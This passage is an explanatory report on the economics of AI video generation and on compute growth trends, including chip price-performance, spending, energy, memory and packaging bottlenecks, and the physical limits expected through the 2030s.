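The closure also ended a December 2025 agreement under which Disney would license more than 200 characters for Sora and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI closed Sora even though the commercial prospects of a consumer video product with Disney's characters were probably as good as any. In October 2026, news reports described talks to license the Sora model to a film start-up. If the talks succeed, the start-up would presumably have to pay for the chips, so OpenAI could earn money from the model without using its own chips.

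### Video competes with coding agents

Economists would say that OpenAI closed Sora because of its opportunity cost, meaning the money the same chips could have earned elsewhere. As an invented example, suppose a chip costs $3 an hour and brings in $4 an hour making videos. If the same chip could bring in $6 an hour running coding agents, which write and test software for paying businesses, the company gives up $2 for every hour the chip spends on video. It might therefore close the video service even though the service is profitable.

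The effect is strongest when chips are scarce. If OpenAI could rent as many chips as it wanted at $3, it would run both services. In 2026 chips were scarce enough that GPU rental prices rose by about 30%, although the rent for a given chip normally falls as newer ones arrive. If price-performance had doubled every two years, the rent for the same amount of computation would have fallen by about 29% in a year. After the 30% rise, it was 1.8 times as high as that trend implied, so a forecast based on the trend would have been almost two years too optimistic.

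Still, rejected takes add more to a film's cost than higher chip rents do. If the whole $400,000 for *Hell Grind* had been chip rent, a 30% increase would have added $120,000. The team could have offset that by generating 49 takes per shot instead of 64. According to Sacra, Higgsfield also claims that moving to another cloud provider cut its computing costs by 45%, which would more than make up for a 30% rise in rents.

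Unlike OpenAI, Google, ByteDance and Kuaishou kept improving their video models in 2026, and Elon Musk's xAI kept investing in its generator, Grok Imagine. Google owns YouTube, and ByteDance and Kuaishou run large video apps, so they can earn advertising money from the videos as well as charge for making them. Google also designs its own AI chips, so it depends less on the chip rental market.

People also spend large amounts on generated video. Higgsfield's revenue reached an annual rate of $400 million in May, according to the Wall Street Journal, though much of that must go straight to the developers whose models it resells. OpenAI's decision is therefore stronger evidence of how much it expected to earn from coding than of whether video can make money.

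Competition for chips hardly matters for a single film, since $400,000 rents only about 400 H100s for two weeks at $3 an hour each. If a million people each ordered a film made as wastefully as *Hell Grind*, the service would need 400 million H100s for the same two weeks. At that scale, video companies would have to outbid companies running coding agents for almost every chip they used, unless better models and methods first cut the computation per film by a factor of thousands.

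Competition for chips could also delay the first good film by making it harder to train better models. A video team that wants a much larger training run has to persuade its company that the chips wouldn't earn more elsewhere, and OpenAI rejected that argument even for a product that was already running.

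## How fast is computing hardware improving, and how much of the growth is simply money?

A video team that can't get more chips can wait for better ones, but most headlines about growth in computing power make it hard to tell how much waiting would help. That growth can mean denser transistors, faster chips, more computation per dollar or just more spending, and the yearly rates for these range from under 20% to 150%.

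### From transistors to spending

The best-known trend is Moore's law, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. AI chips have recently relied on this less than one might expect. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, used versions of the same manufacturing process for the H100 and the next generation, Blackwell. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) predicted that the generation after Blackwell, Rubin, would gain a factor of 1.7 from a newer process. That would be about 14% a year over the roughly four years between the first H100s and the first Rubin chips.

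Speed per chip has grown faster, by about 36% a year for operations on 16-bit numbers, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Heffernan cites in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*. He also cites a study of Nvidia's data-centre chips by Del Sozzo, Fleming, Flamm and Thompson, which found growth of 62% a year, or a doubling every 1.43 years. Some of this growth comes from making chips bigger. Dean expected a Rubin chip to be six times as fast as an H100 but to use 2.4 times as much silicon, so speed per unit area would rise only 2.5 times.

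The price of generating a film depends on price-performance, or how much computing performance a dollar buys. Epoch AI measures this by dividing the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. From early 2023 to the end of 2025, a dollar bought 49% more performance each year, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. An older Epoch AI estimate of about 30% a year is below that range.

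The new estimate covers only three years of uneven progress. Price-performance rose just 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. But comparing chips over a longer period also gives growth of about 49% a year. Nvidia's GB300, a late Blackwell chip, offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016.

Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 in Epoch AI's data, because Google pays its manufacturing partners directly while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. This may partly explain why Google can sell AI-generated video so cheaply.

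Energy efficiency determines how much computing a power supply can support. It improved about 1.28x a year for chips released between 2010 and 2024, according to Epoch AI, and Heffernan gives 1.34x for whole AI supercomputers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power grew around fourfold a year. Its computing per watt therefore rose by about a third a year, which fits these rates.

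Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, has grown more slowly than speed. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, an older study, found that bandwidth doubled every 4.1 years, compared with 2.3 years for speed. The combined bandwidth of all AI chips shipped has still grown 4.0 to 4.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI, because companies have bought many more chips.

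The total compute of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The table also includes spending on chips, summed from Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, and the number of chips in the leading AI supercomputers, which Heffernan takes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The last column shows how much each would grow if its rate lasted ten years.

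| What grows | Growth a year | Period | After ten years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 1.18x | long-run trend, older study | 5x | Epoch AI |
| Energy efficiency per chip | 1.28x | 2010 to 2024 | 12x | Epoch AI |
| Price-performance, older estimate | 1.3x | long-run trend | 14x | Epoch AI |
| Speed per chip, 16-bit | 1.36x | long-run trend to 2024 | 22x | Heffernan |
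| Transistors per chip | 1.41x | Moore's rule of thumb | 32x | |
| Price-performance, newer estimate | 1.49x | 2023 to 2025 | 54x | Epoch AI |
| Chips in a leading supercomputer | 1.6x | 2019 to 2025 | 110x | Heffernan |
| Spending on AI chips | 2.2x | 2023 to 2025 | 3,300x | Epoch AI |
| Compute sold each quarter | 2.5x | since 2024 | 9,500x | Epoch AI |

### Better chips or more money?

The compute sold in a year is the money spent multiplied by price-performance, so one can separate the two. In 2025 dollars:

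| Year | Spending on AI chips | Growth in spending | Growth in price-performance | Growth in compute sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | | | |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1x | 1.23x | 3.8x |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6x | 1.91x | 3.1x |

Over the two years, the compute sold grew almost twelvefold, or by about 3.6 doublings. Higher spending accounts for 2.3 of those doublings, about two-thirds of the growth, and better chips account for 1.2. Spending's share fell from about 85% in 2024 to a little over 40% in 2025, when Blackwell chips arrived and spending grew more slowly.

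Dividing the 2.5x yearly growth in compute by the 1.49x yearly growth in price-performance gives about 1.7x yearly growth in spending. This estimate is rough because the compute rate includes part of 2026, while the price-performance rate stops at the end of 2025.

Dean's forecast splits the growth similarly, into 1.35x a year from more efficient chips and 1.65x from producing more of them, for a total of about 2.25x. But Dean measures chips by silicon area and Epoch AI measures them in dollars, so if Nvidia cut its prices, Epoch AI's measure of price-performance would rise while Dean's measure of efficiency stayed the same.

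The world's stock of AI compute grew faster in 2025 than Dean expected. It tripled, according to Epoch AI, while Dean had forecast growth of about 2.1x, from 8.5 million to 18 million H100-equivalents.

Money matters even more for training. *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of leading language models grows 5x a year and the cost of training them grows 3.5x. If both rates cover similar periods, money accounts for almost 80% of the growth in compute. According to Epoch AI, the performance of leading supercomputers grew 2.5x a year while their hardware costs doubled each year, so money accounts for about three-quarters of that growth.

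A developer can also increase its training compute by putting more of its chips in one place. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024 and is now 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At the efficiency that Delavande and colleagues measured, that site could train a model on a thousand feature films at 720p, with full attention, in about 15 hours. If no developer has trained such a model, a lack of chips is probably not the reason.

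### How mixing up the rates changes a forecast

The reported $400,000 compute bill for *Hell Grind* shows how much depends on choosing the right rate. Suppose a team makes the same film ten years later, with the same model and the same number of discarded takes, and only the hardware has improved:

| Yearly rate | What the rate measures | Compute bill after ten years | Time until the bill falls to $100 |
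|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | price-performance, older estimate | $29,000 | 32 years |
| 1.49x | price-performance, newer estimate | $7,400 | 21 years |
| 2.5x | compute sold each quarter | $42 | 9 years |

The last row is a mistake because the world buys 2.5 times as much compute each year as the year before partly by spending more, which doesn't help a filmmaker with a fixed budget. Even the correct row is very uncertain, since the 90% range for price-performance gives a bill of $2,500 to $18,500.

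The press also mixes up these rates. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues write in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that data centres hold about 20 million AI chips and that this number should double every nine months, reaching about 200 million by the end of 2028. But Epoch AI gives nine months as the doubling time for the computing capacity added each quarter, which grows partly because newer chips are more powerful. At Dean's rate of 1.65x a year, the number of chips would grow from 20 million at the end of 2025 to about 90 million at the end of 2028.

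The 2.5x rate instead helps estimate how many films the world's chips could generate at once, so it matters for a service that makes personal films for millions of people.

Spending on AI chips may not keep growing at this rate for ten years. If it grew 1.7-fold each year from $196 billion in 2025, it would reach about $35 trillion in 2035, more than the US economy now produces in a year. Signs of strain have already appeared. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the capital spending of five large technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

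Growth has already slowed once, from roughly 6x in 2023 to 2.5x since. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and the slowdown might only be a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive.

Part of the early surge also came from conditions that can't recur. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that, before ChatGPT, the industry already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for games, and its factories could easily switch to new designs. Dean estimates that AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's most suitable production lines in 2023 and might use up to 40% by 2027. After that, he expects production to grow only about 1.25x a year. With his 1.35x a year from better chips, total compute would grow about 1.7x a year. Over ten years, that is about 190-fold, compared with 3,300-fold at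 his earlier rate.

### Gains from shorter numbers

Chips have also become faster by working with less precise numbers. A computer can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits (binary digits). Shorter numbers take up less memory, and the circuits that multiply them are smaller, so more circuits fit on a chip. Baseten, which runs AI models for customers, gives the rule of thumb that speed doubles each time the number of bits halves. By that rule, going from 32 bits to 4 makes a chip eight times as fast.

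The switch to 16-bit numbers brought an even larger gain because it came with circuits built for matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks. *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates, from limited data, that 16-bit arithmetic on these circuits is about ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Halving the bits explains only a factor of two. The other factor of five comes from the specialised circuits, and chips that already have them can't gain it again.

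Epoch AI corrects its price-performance figures for precision by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it processes. A chip that processes twice as many numbers per second, each half as long, therefore gets the same score. On this measure, the GB300 is roughly 200 times as fast as the P100. But the P100's fastest format had 16 bits and the GB300's has 4, so operations per second rose about 800-fold. Shorter numbers account for two of the nearly ten doublings in operations per second over those nine years.

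Using fewer bits per number can add little more speed. A 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, a 2-bit number four and a 1-bit number two. Even if models worked perfectly with single bits, chips would gain only another factor of four. Mao and colleagues found that an image model can lose detail below two bits per parameter, so a factor of two seems more realistic. Over ten years, a doubling would add 7% a year, compared with the 17% a year gained from lower precision between the P100 and the GB300.

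Video developers may have somewhat more left to gain from lower precision than chip designers do. TurboDiffusion uses 8-bit numbers, so it could move to 4 bits on existing chips if that doesn't degrade the picture. A forecaster can combine the 49% rate with TurboDiffusion's savings without counting the 8-bit gain twice, because the rate excludes changes in precision.

### The Inference Performance Index

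Peak speed is a poor guide to how many AI agents a chip can run. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, and it usually writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read all the parameters the model uses but does only two operations with each. An H100 can do roughly 300 16-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, so with a single user its arithmetic units would be idle almost all the time.

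Serving many users at once helps, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. But each user has a separate cache of keys and values, which becomes very large in long tasks. The hypothetical language model in the novel example would need about 860 gigabytes of cache for a context of 262,000 tokens, more than ten H100s can hold. Real models use techniques that shrink the cache, but according to SemiAnalysis, long conversations still fill a chip's fast memory and force operators to move caches to slower storage.

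For this reason, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. In the standard task, each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache, and the model processes about 1,000 new ones, according to iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

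By this measure, the agent capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6x between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, with a 90% range of 4.2x to 5.1x. Their peak speed on 8-bit numbers grew only 2.6x. Most of the difference comes from Blackwell, which made up half of the peak speed but about 73% of the agent capacity. A GB300 has eight times the agent capacity of an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory.

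The index is a calculation, and real systems can fall well short of it. The GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput when Epoch AI tested it with the language model Kimi K3. The 4.6x growth would still be right if older chips fell short by the same proportion, but the true growth may be smaller because engineers have had longer to tune software for those chips.

Agent capacity will probably also grow more slowly from now on. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3x as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, and the total can't keep growing 4.6x a year if the additions grow only 3.3x. Epoch AI also expects a gain of about 2.2x per chip from the GB300 to Rubin, compared with 8x from the H200 to the GB300.

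### Does video gain as much?

For models that generate a whole video clip at once, the 2.6x growth in peak speed is probably a better guide than the 4.6x figure for agents. HunyuanVideo processes 118,800 tokens at once, far more than the few hundred that keep an H100's arithmetic units busy, so arithmetic is likely its bottleneck. Baseten also names arithmetic as the bottleneck for video generation. Even 2.6x may be too high if software doesn't make full use of the new chips. Neither figure shows how fast the price of a clip is falling, because both include the extra chips that companies bought.

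Causal models with long memories could gain more, because they have to store large caches. Wang and colleagues calculated that LingBot's cache grows by 17 gigabytes for each second of video. At that rate, an H100's 80 gigabytes would hold less than five seconds of video, and a GB300's 288 gigabytes would hold about 17. The cache for a whole film made with HunyuanVideo, calculated at 96 terabytes, would fit on about 330 GB300s instead of 1,200 H100s. NVIDIA also connects GB300s in groups of 72 with fast links, which should make it easier to spread a cache over many of them.

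A film-making system would also run language models as agents to write the script and direct the production. That work should benefit from most of the 4.6x, but it accounts for very little of the computation. Checking the footage is more like video generation, because the model reads thousands of tokens at once and writes only a short verdict. Baseten says the speed of arithmetic limits this kind of reading too.

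The uneven gains could make it harder for video teams to get chips. If a new chip runs eight times as many agents but generates only three times as much video, its owner has more reason than before to use it for agents. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for language-model tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, so prices for agent work may not fall as they normally would when capacity grows.

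## What could slow the growth of computing power over the next decade?

In August 2024, when the largest AI training runs had been growing about fourfold each year, Epoch AI published a study of what might stop that growth before 2030. Epoch AI concluded that a run of about $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP, or 10,000 times GPT-4's estimated training compute, would probably be feasible by then. This matches the trend, since the largest runs at the time took about $5\times10^{25}$ FLOP and six years of fourfold growth multiply that by about 4,100. Epoch AI therefore expected nothing to force a slowdown before 2030 if somebody was willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

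A video model for films could probably be trained with much less computing power. With HunyuanVideo's design and full attention at 720p, $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP would be enough for one training pass over 5.4 million feature films, probably more than people have ever made. Limits on the largest training runs therefore affect films mostly through the price of chips, the number of chips left for video, and the language models that would plan the films.

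The study looked at four possible limits:

| Possible limit | What Epoch AI thought available by 2030 | Largest training run this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | $1\times10^{28}$ to $3\times10^{29}$ FLOP |
| Power at several linked sites | 2 to 45 GW | $2\times10^{28}$ to $2\times10^{30}$ FLOP |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for one run | $1\times10^{29}$ to $5\times10^{30}$ FLOP |
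| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | $6\times10^{28}$ to $2\times10^{32}$ FLOP |
| Latency (unavoidable delays) | nine months of training at most | $3\times10^{30}$ to $1\times10^{32}$ FLOP |

A training run has to fit within all of these limits at once, so the tightest one sets its maximum size. Epoch AI gave each assumption a range, then repeatedly drew random values from those ranges and calculated the largest possible run. In these simulations, power was most likely to be the tightest limit, followed by chips. Even the low estimate for linked sites, $2\times10^{28}$ FLOP, is 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute.

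### Power

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model that Meta trained with about $4\times10^{25}$ FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needed 1,700 watts, including its share of the networking, cooling and other equipment, so the run needed 27 megawatts.

A run of $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. With the same chips and methods it would need about 136 GW, more than a tenth of all the generating capacity in the United States. Epoch AI expected three changes to bring this down. Chips do about 1.28 times more computation per watt each year, which makes a factor of 4 by 2030. Training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers saves another factor of 2. And training runs have been getting 20% longer each year, so a run in 2030 could last three times as long as Llama's 72 days:

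$$27\text{ MW} \times \frac{5{,}000}{4\times2\times3} \approx 5.6\text{ GW}$$

Epoch AI rounds this to 6 GW. The last factor, making the run three times as long, cuts the power it draws to a third but doesn't save energy. If competition forced a developer to finish in 72 days, the run would need 17 GW.

Six gigawatts is slightly more than the study projected for any single site, so the developer would have to train for longer or link several sites. The study estimated that US data centres had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024 and would have about 90 GW in 2030 if they grew 15% a year. Other uses would take 60 GW of the 2030 capacity, leaving 30 GW for AI. A company with a third of that 30 GW would have about 8 GW for a single training run if it used 80% of its share.

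Data centres that train a model together have to combine their adjustments to it after every batch of training data. Light needs about 110 milliseconds for the necessary trips around an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre, which leaves time for 240 million updates in 300 days. That is enough for a training run of $6\times10^{31}$ FLOP, so distance isn't a serious obstacle. The amount of data the sites must exchange is a bigger one. With a single 2024 network switch, each exchange for a model with 16 trillion parameters would take about five seconds, and the largest feasible run would be $3\times10^{28}$ FLOP. But a company can use many switches in parallel, and Epoch AI expected links fast enough for $3\times10^{29}$ to $2\times10^{31}$ FLOP by 2030. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, so the approach already works on a smaller scale.

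So far, the power forecast looks too low. The study projected that AI capacity in the US would grow 47% a year from 3 GW at the end of 2023, which implies about 8 GW by mid-2026. In July 2026, Epoch AI put the power drawn by AI computing worldwide at tens of gigawatts, and according to its *AI chips* page, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US. Even if the world total was only 20 GW, the US share would be about 14 GW.

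Electricity is also cheap compared with chips. The study estimated that building and operating gas power plants for a training run would add about 20% to the cost of H100s. By 2030 it would add about 40%, because a dollar's worth of chips would do eight times as much computation at a quarter of the energy per operation, and so would use twice as much power.

Connecting power plants to the grid takes longer than building them. Gas and solar plants can be built in under two years, but the study found that new plants in the US waited five years on average for a connection. Transformers took up to two years to arrive, and new transmission lines typically took ten years. One reason for optimism is that the US added 250 GW of gas power in the 2000s. A company can also put a power plant next to its data centre, although, according to the study, it is doubtful that any planned US plant could support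 a site of more than 3 GW by 2030.

A service for personal films could reach this limit sooner than a single film would. The original HunyuanVideo method would take 500 to 830 H100-hours to make a 100-minute film. At 1,700 watts per chip, making a million of these films a day would draw 35 to 59 GW, more than the study projected for all AI in the US in 2030. If newer methods cut the computation by a factor of 75 to 100, the service would draw less than 1 GW.

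### Data and latency

Larger models need more training data. A common rule of thumb allows 20 tokens for each parameter, and training takes about six FLOP per parameter and token. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of text without duplicates. By the rule, that is enough for 25 trillion parameters:

$$6 \times (25\times10^{12}) \times (500\times10^{12}) = 7.5\times10^{28}\text{ FLOP}$$

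This falls short of $2\times10^{29}$, but adding images and video could nearly double the data. Because the model grows with the data, the feasible compute would more than triple, to about $2.4\times10^{29}$ FLOP. The study's range for data is far wider than its ranges for the other limits because nobody knows how much of the web is good enough to use or how many times a model can usefully train on the same text.

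The rule of 20 could also be wrong for newer models that use only some of their parameters for each token. If such a model did best with 240 tokens per parameter in use, 500 trillion tokens would be enough for only $6\times10^{27}$ FLOP of training. Developers might then repeat their data or generate more. According to the study, generated data is promising for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but its usefulness for other subjects is less certain.

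Developers of video models would run out of compute long before they ran out of footage, though much of the footage would be useless for films. The study estimated that the internet holds around 10 trillion seconds of video, or more than 300,000 years. HunyuanVideo's design uses about 1,000 times as many tokens per second of 720p footage as Epoch AI assumed for a language model. A single training pass over all that video in five-second clips would take about $8\times10^{28}$ FLOP.

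Latency is a more distant limit. A network has to finish one layer before it starts the next, and one batch of data before it can learn from the next. Adding chips doesn't remove these delays. If a model has 1,000 layers and each adds 400 microseconds per batch, roughly the delay Epoch AI calculated for a very large cluster of H100s, each batch takes at least 0.4 seconds. Nine months then leave time for about 59 million batches. With 60 million tokens in each batch, a run that follows the 20-token rule would use about $3.8\times10^{30}$ FLOP, 19 times as much as the run projected for 2030. Larger batches or faster connections between chips would raise the limit.

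### Packaging and memory

The study estimated that a run of $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, about as many as all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. A company that could get a fifth of the world's supply could do the run once total sales reached about 100 million H100-equivalents. About 13 million were sold in 2025, and if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will pass 100 million during 2027.

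AI chip production depends on logic dies to do the arithmetic, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to hold the data, and advanced packaging to join the two with dense wiring on a thin layer of silicon. TSMC, which also makes most of the dies, calls its packaging process CoWoS. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, measured by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. This suggests that packaging and memory, rather than logic, limited the output of AI chips that year.

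Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, until TSMC expanded and the shortage moved elsewhere. TSMC's packaging capacity rose nearly fivefold in two years, from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025. The 2024 study had expected growth of 30% to 100% a year, which would have been at most a fourfold rise over the same period. People who think that money removes bottlenecks can therefore cite packaging as a good example.

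HBM then became the bottleneck, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. All three manufacturers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, have effectively sold out. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and for the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Newer AI chips worsen the shortage because they use more memory. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 for the H200.

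Memory's share of the cost of AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. The size of the rise is uncertain, because the ranges with every cost at its least favourable extreme are 42 to 62% for early 2024 and 54 to 73% for late 2025. Total spending on components, which is clearer, rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

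Higher component prices reduce how much computing power a company can buy with a given budget. *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026) attributes about $25 billion, or 13%, of Microsoft's planned $190 billion in capital spending for its 2026 financial year to higher component prices. Meta raised its spending plan by $10 billion for the same reason. A forecaster who converted these budgets into chips at the previous year's prices would overestimate how many chips the companies can buy.

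The Washington think tank CNAS reached a similar conclusion in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026). It says that chip production has become a binding constraint on AI computing because new factories take years to build, and that rising prices could make chips unaffordable for researchers. Small film companies would presumably have the same problem. Expensive memory would most affect causal video models, which have to store large caches.

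The supply of logic chips may be the next bottleneck. Nvidia's Rubin chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which is also used to make phone and computer chips. If AI chips used 12% of advanced production in 2025, the same factories could make about eight times as many if they made nothing else. AI companies can probably outbid phone makers for much of that capacity. Beyond that, output can grow only as fast as factory capacity, which the study projected would grow 5 to 20% a year at the most advanced factories.

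The concentration of AI chip production in Taiwan could also slow growth. A single company there makes almost all the leading AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). An analyst quoted in I-Connect007's *Advanced Packaging Key to AI Chip Performance as Moore's Law Slows* puts Taiwan's share of the advanced packaging market, excluding HBM assembly, at 90% in 2024 and expects it to still be close to 70% in 2030. A war or a severe earthquake in Taiwan could stop most of the supply at once, and factories elsewhere would take years to replace it.

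### Running out of other companies' chips

A leading AI company can increase its computing power faster than the world does by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Even with xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, the share was probably under half. The rest served cloud customers, smaller developers, recommendation systems and other uses, including image and video generation.

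Suppose the top two start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share after $t$ years is

$$20\% \times \left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^{t}$$

These companies' share of the chip supply doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that, their computing power can't grow much faster than chip production, so faster growth would require the whole industry to speed up. Long before then, they would be taking chips from everyone else, which could hurt companies that specialise in video.

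Once the current room for growth runs out, keeping computing power growing fourfold a year would require capital spending to more than double each year, according to Epoch AI. If a dollar buys 49% more computing power each year, spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold annually. From the $1 trillion that Epoch AI suggests for 2027, it would reach about $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of what the world economy now produces. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI made the economy grow much faster.

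Optimists reply that AI companies' revenue has been growing fast enough to pay for more chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026 and was reportedly near $45 billion by May. Epoch AI's *Publications* page puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion a year. These figures suggest that revenue could cover much of the spending on compute, although it also has to pay for staff and other expenses. The 2024 study argued that employers worldwide pay about $60 trillion a year for labour, so AI that could do even part of that work would justify trillions of dollars of investment. Nobody yet knows whether AI can earn that much.

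### Longer waits for larger projects

Even willing investors may have to wait for results. Epoch AI argues that they won't pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once, because they can't be sure it will make money. They are more likely to expand in stages, see how well the resulting models sell and then decide whether to continue. But each stage takes longer than the last:

| Compute investment by one company | What it has to do | Time before it can use the compute |
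|---|---|---|
| under $30 million | rent chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buy chips | about half a year |
| $3 billion | build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | pay for major upgrades to a chip factory | about 2 years |
| $300 billion | pay for a new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

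Much of the delay in upgrading a factory comes from equipment. The machines, which come largely from the Dutch company ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive. The factory then needs time to install them and get most of its chips to work.

On average, each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to the wait for new computing capacity. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have $1 trillion worth around 2030, but Epoch AI estimates that longer waits would delay this to about 2035. Epoch AI acknowledges that the waits might grow only half as fast. xAI, for example, built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when such projects normally take a year or two.

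Spending in 2026 has shown no sign of this slowdown. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, compared with 2.2-fold growth in the original trend. The argument could still hold, because the longest waits apply only to investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. But a forecast that applied the slowdown from 2025 onwards would already be too pessimistic.

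### What if budgets level off after 2028?

Some forecasters expect growth in computing power to slow after 2028 because of the cost of the largest training systems. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. In 2026, its site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips, with about 160 times as much computing power, an increase of 3.55-fold a year. The Abilene system costs roughly $25 billion, and costs have been rising about 2.35-fold a year, so a system on the same trend would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. These forecasters find $140 billion just about plausible, but doubt that anyone will pay $770 billion unless AI becomes far more useful.

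If budgets stopped growing at that point, all further growth would have to come from better chips. From 2022 to 2028, the computing power of the largest system would have grown 2,000-fold. If price-performance improved 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. At Epoch AI's newer rate of 1.49-fold, it would take until about 2047. If budgets instead rose by 10% a year, it would take until around 2045 at the older 1.4-fold rate.

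Nvidia's profit margins may fall as Google and Amazon offer more of their own chips. If all of the avoidable margin disappeared, training systems might cost up to 60% less, a one-time saving equivalent to almost three years of chip improvement. But growing chip sales help pay for research into better chips, so if sales stopped growing, price-performance might also improve more slowly.

Even if the world bought only as much new computing power each year as it did in 2025, its total stock would triple by the end of 2028, ignoring chips that wear out. Epoch AI argues similarly that if the leading laboratories' spending stayed flat, their stock of computing power could keep growing for years, chips would still improve, and they could keep training new models. A film company with a fixed budget depends mainly on falling prices, so the end of the spending boom would affect it less than the largest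 laboratories. It might even find chips easier to rent.

### Physical limits in the 2030s

The size of atoms limits how small transistors can get, and so how many fit on a chip. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* models the effect of this limit using data on 1,948 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021. Transistor size and the number of processing cores explained almost all the improvement in the chips' performance. With the physical limits on transistor size included, the model predicts that progress will stop between 2027 and 2035, at $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ ordinary 32-bit operations a second. An H100 reaches about $6.7\times10^{13}$, so by this estimate chips could become 1.5 to 15 times as fast.

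The prediction covers only chips of the same general kind and leaves out most of the speed that AI chips have gained from special circuits for matrix multiplication and from shorter numbers. Shorter numbers can add little more speed, though, and *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) reports that counting them nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. Even if the prediction is right, prices could keep falling, because the same transistor can become cheaper to make.

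Energy leaves more room. Every time an ordinary transistor switches, it turns some energy into heat, and it can't use too little without becoming unreliable. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put the minimum between $3\times10^{-20}$ and $10^{-18}$ joules per switch. They assumed that a 4-bit operation needs between 30 and 3,000 switches. The number of operations per joule is then

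$$\frac{1}{\text{energy per switch}\times\text{switches per operation}}$$

which gives a range from $3.3\times10^{14}$ to $1.1\times10^{18}$, with a midpoint of $1.9\times10^{16}$. The energy lost in wires and through leaking transistors lowers the final estimate to $4.7\times10^{15}$, about 200 times better than chips of 2023. In a summary, Ho and colleagues give a range of 50 to 1,000 times. If efficiency keeps improving by 28% a year, chips would reach this limit between about 2039 and 2051, after the end of the coming decade.

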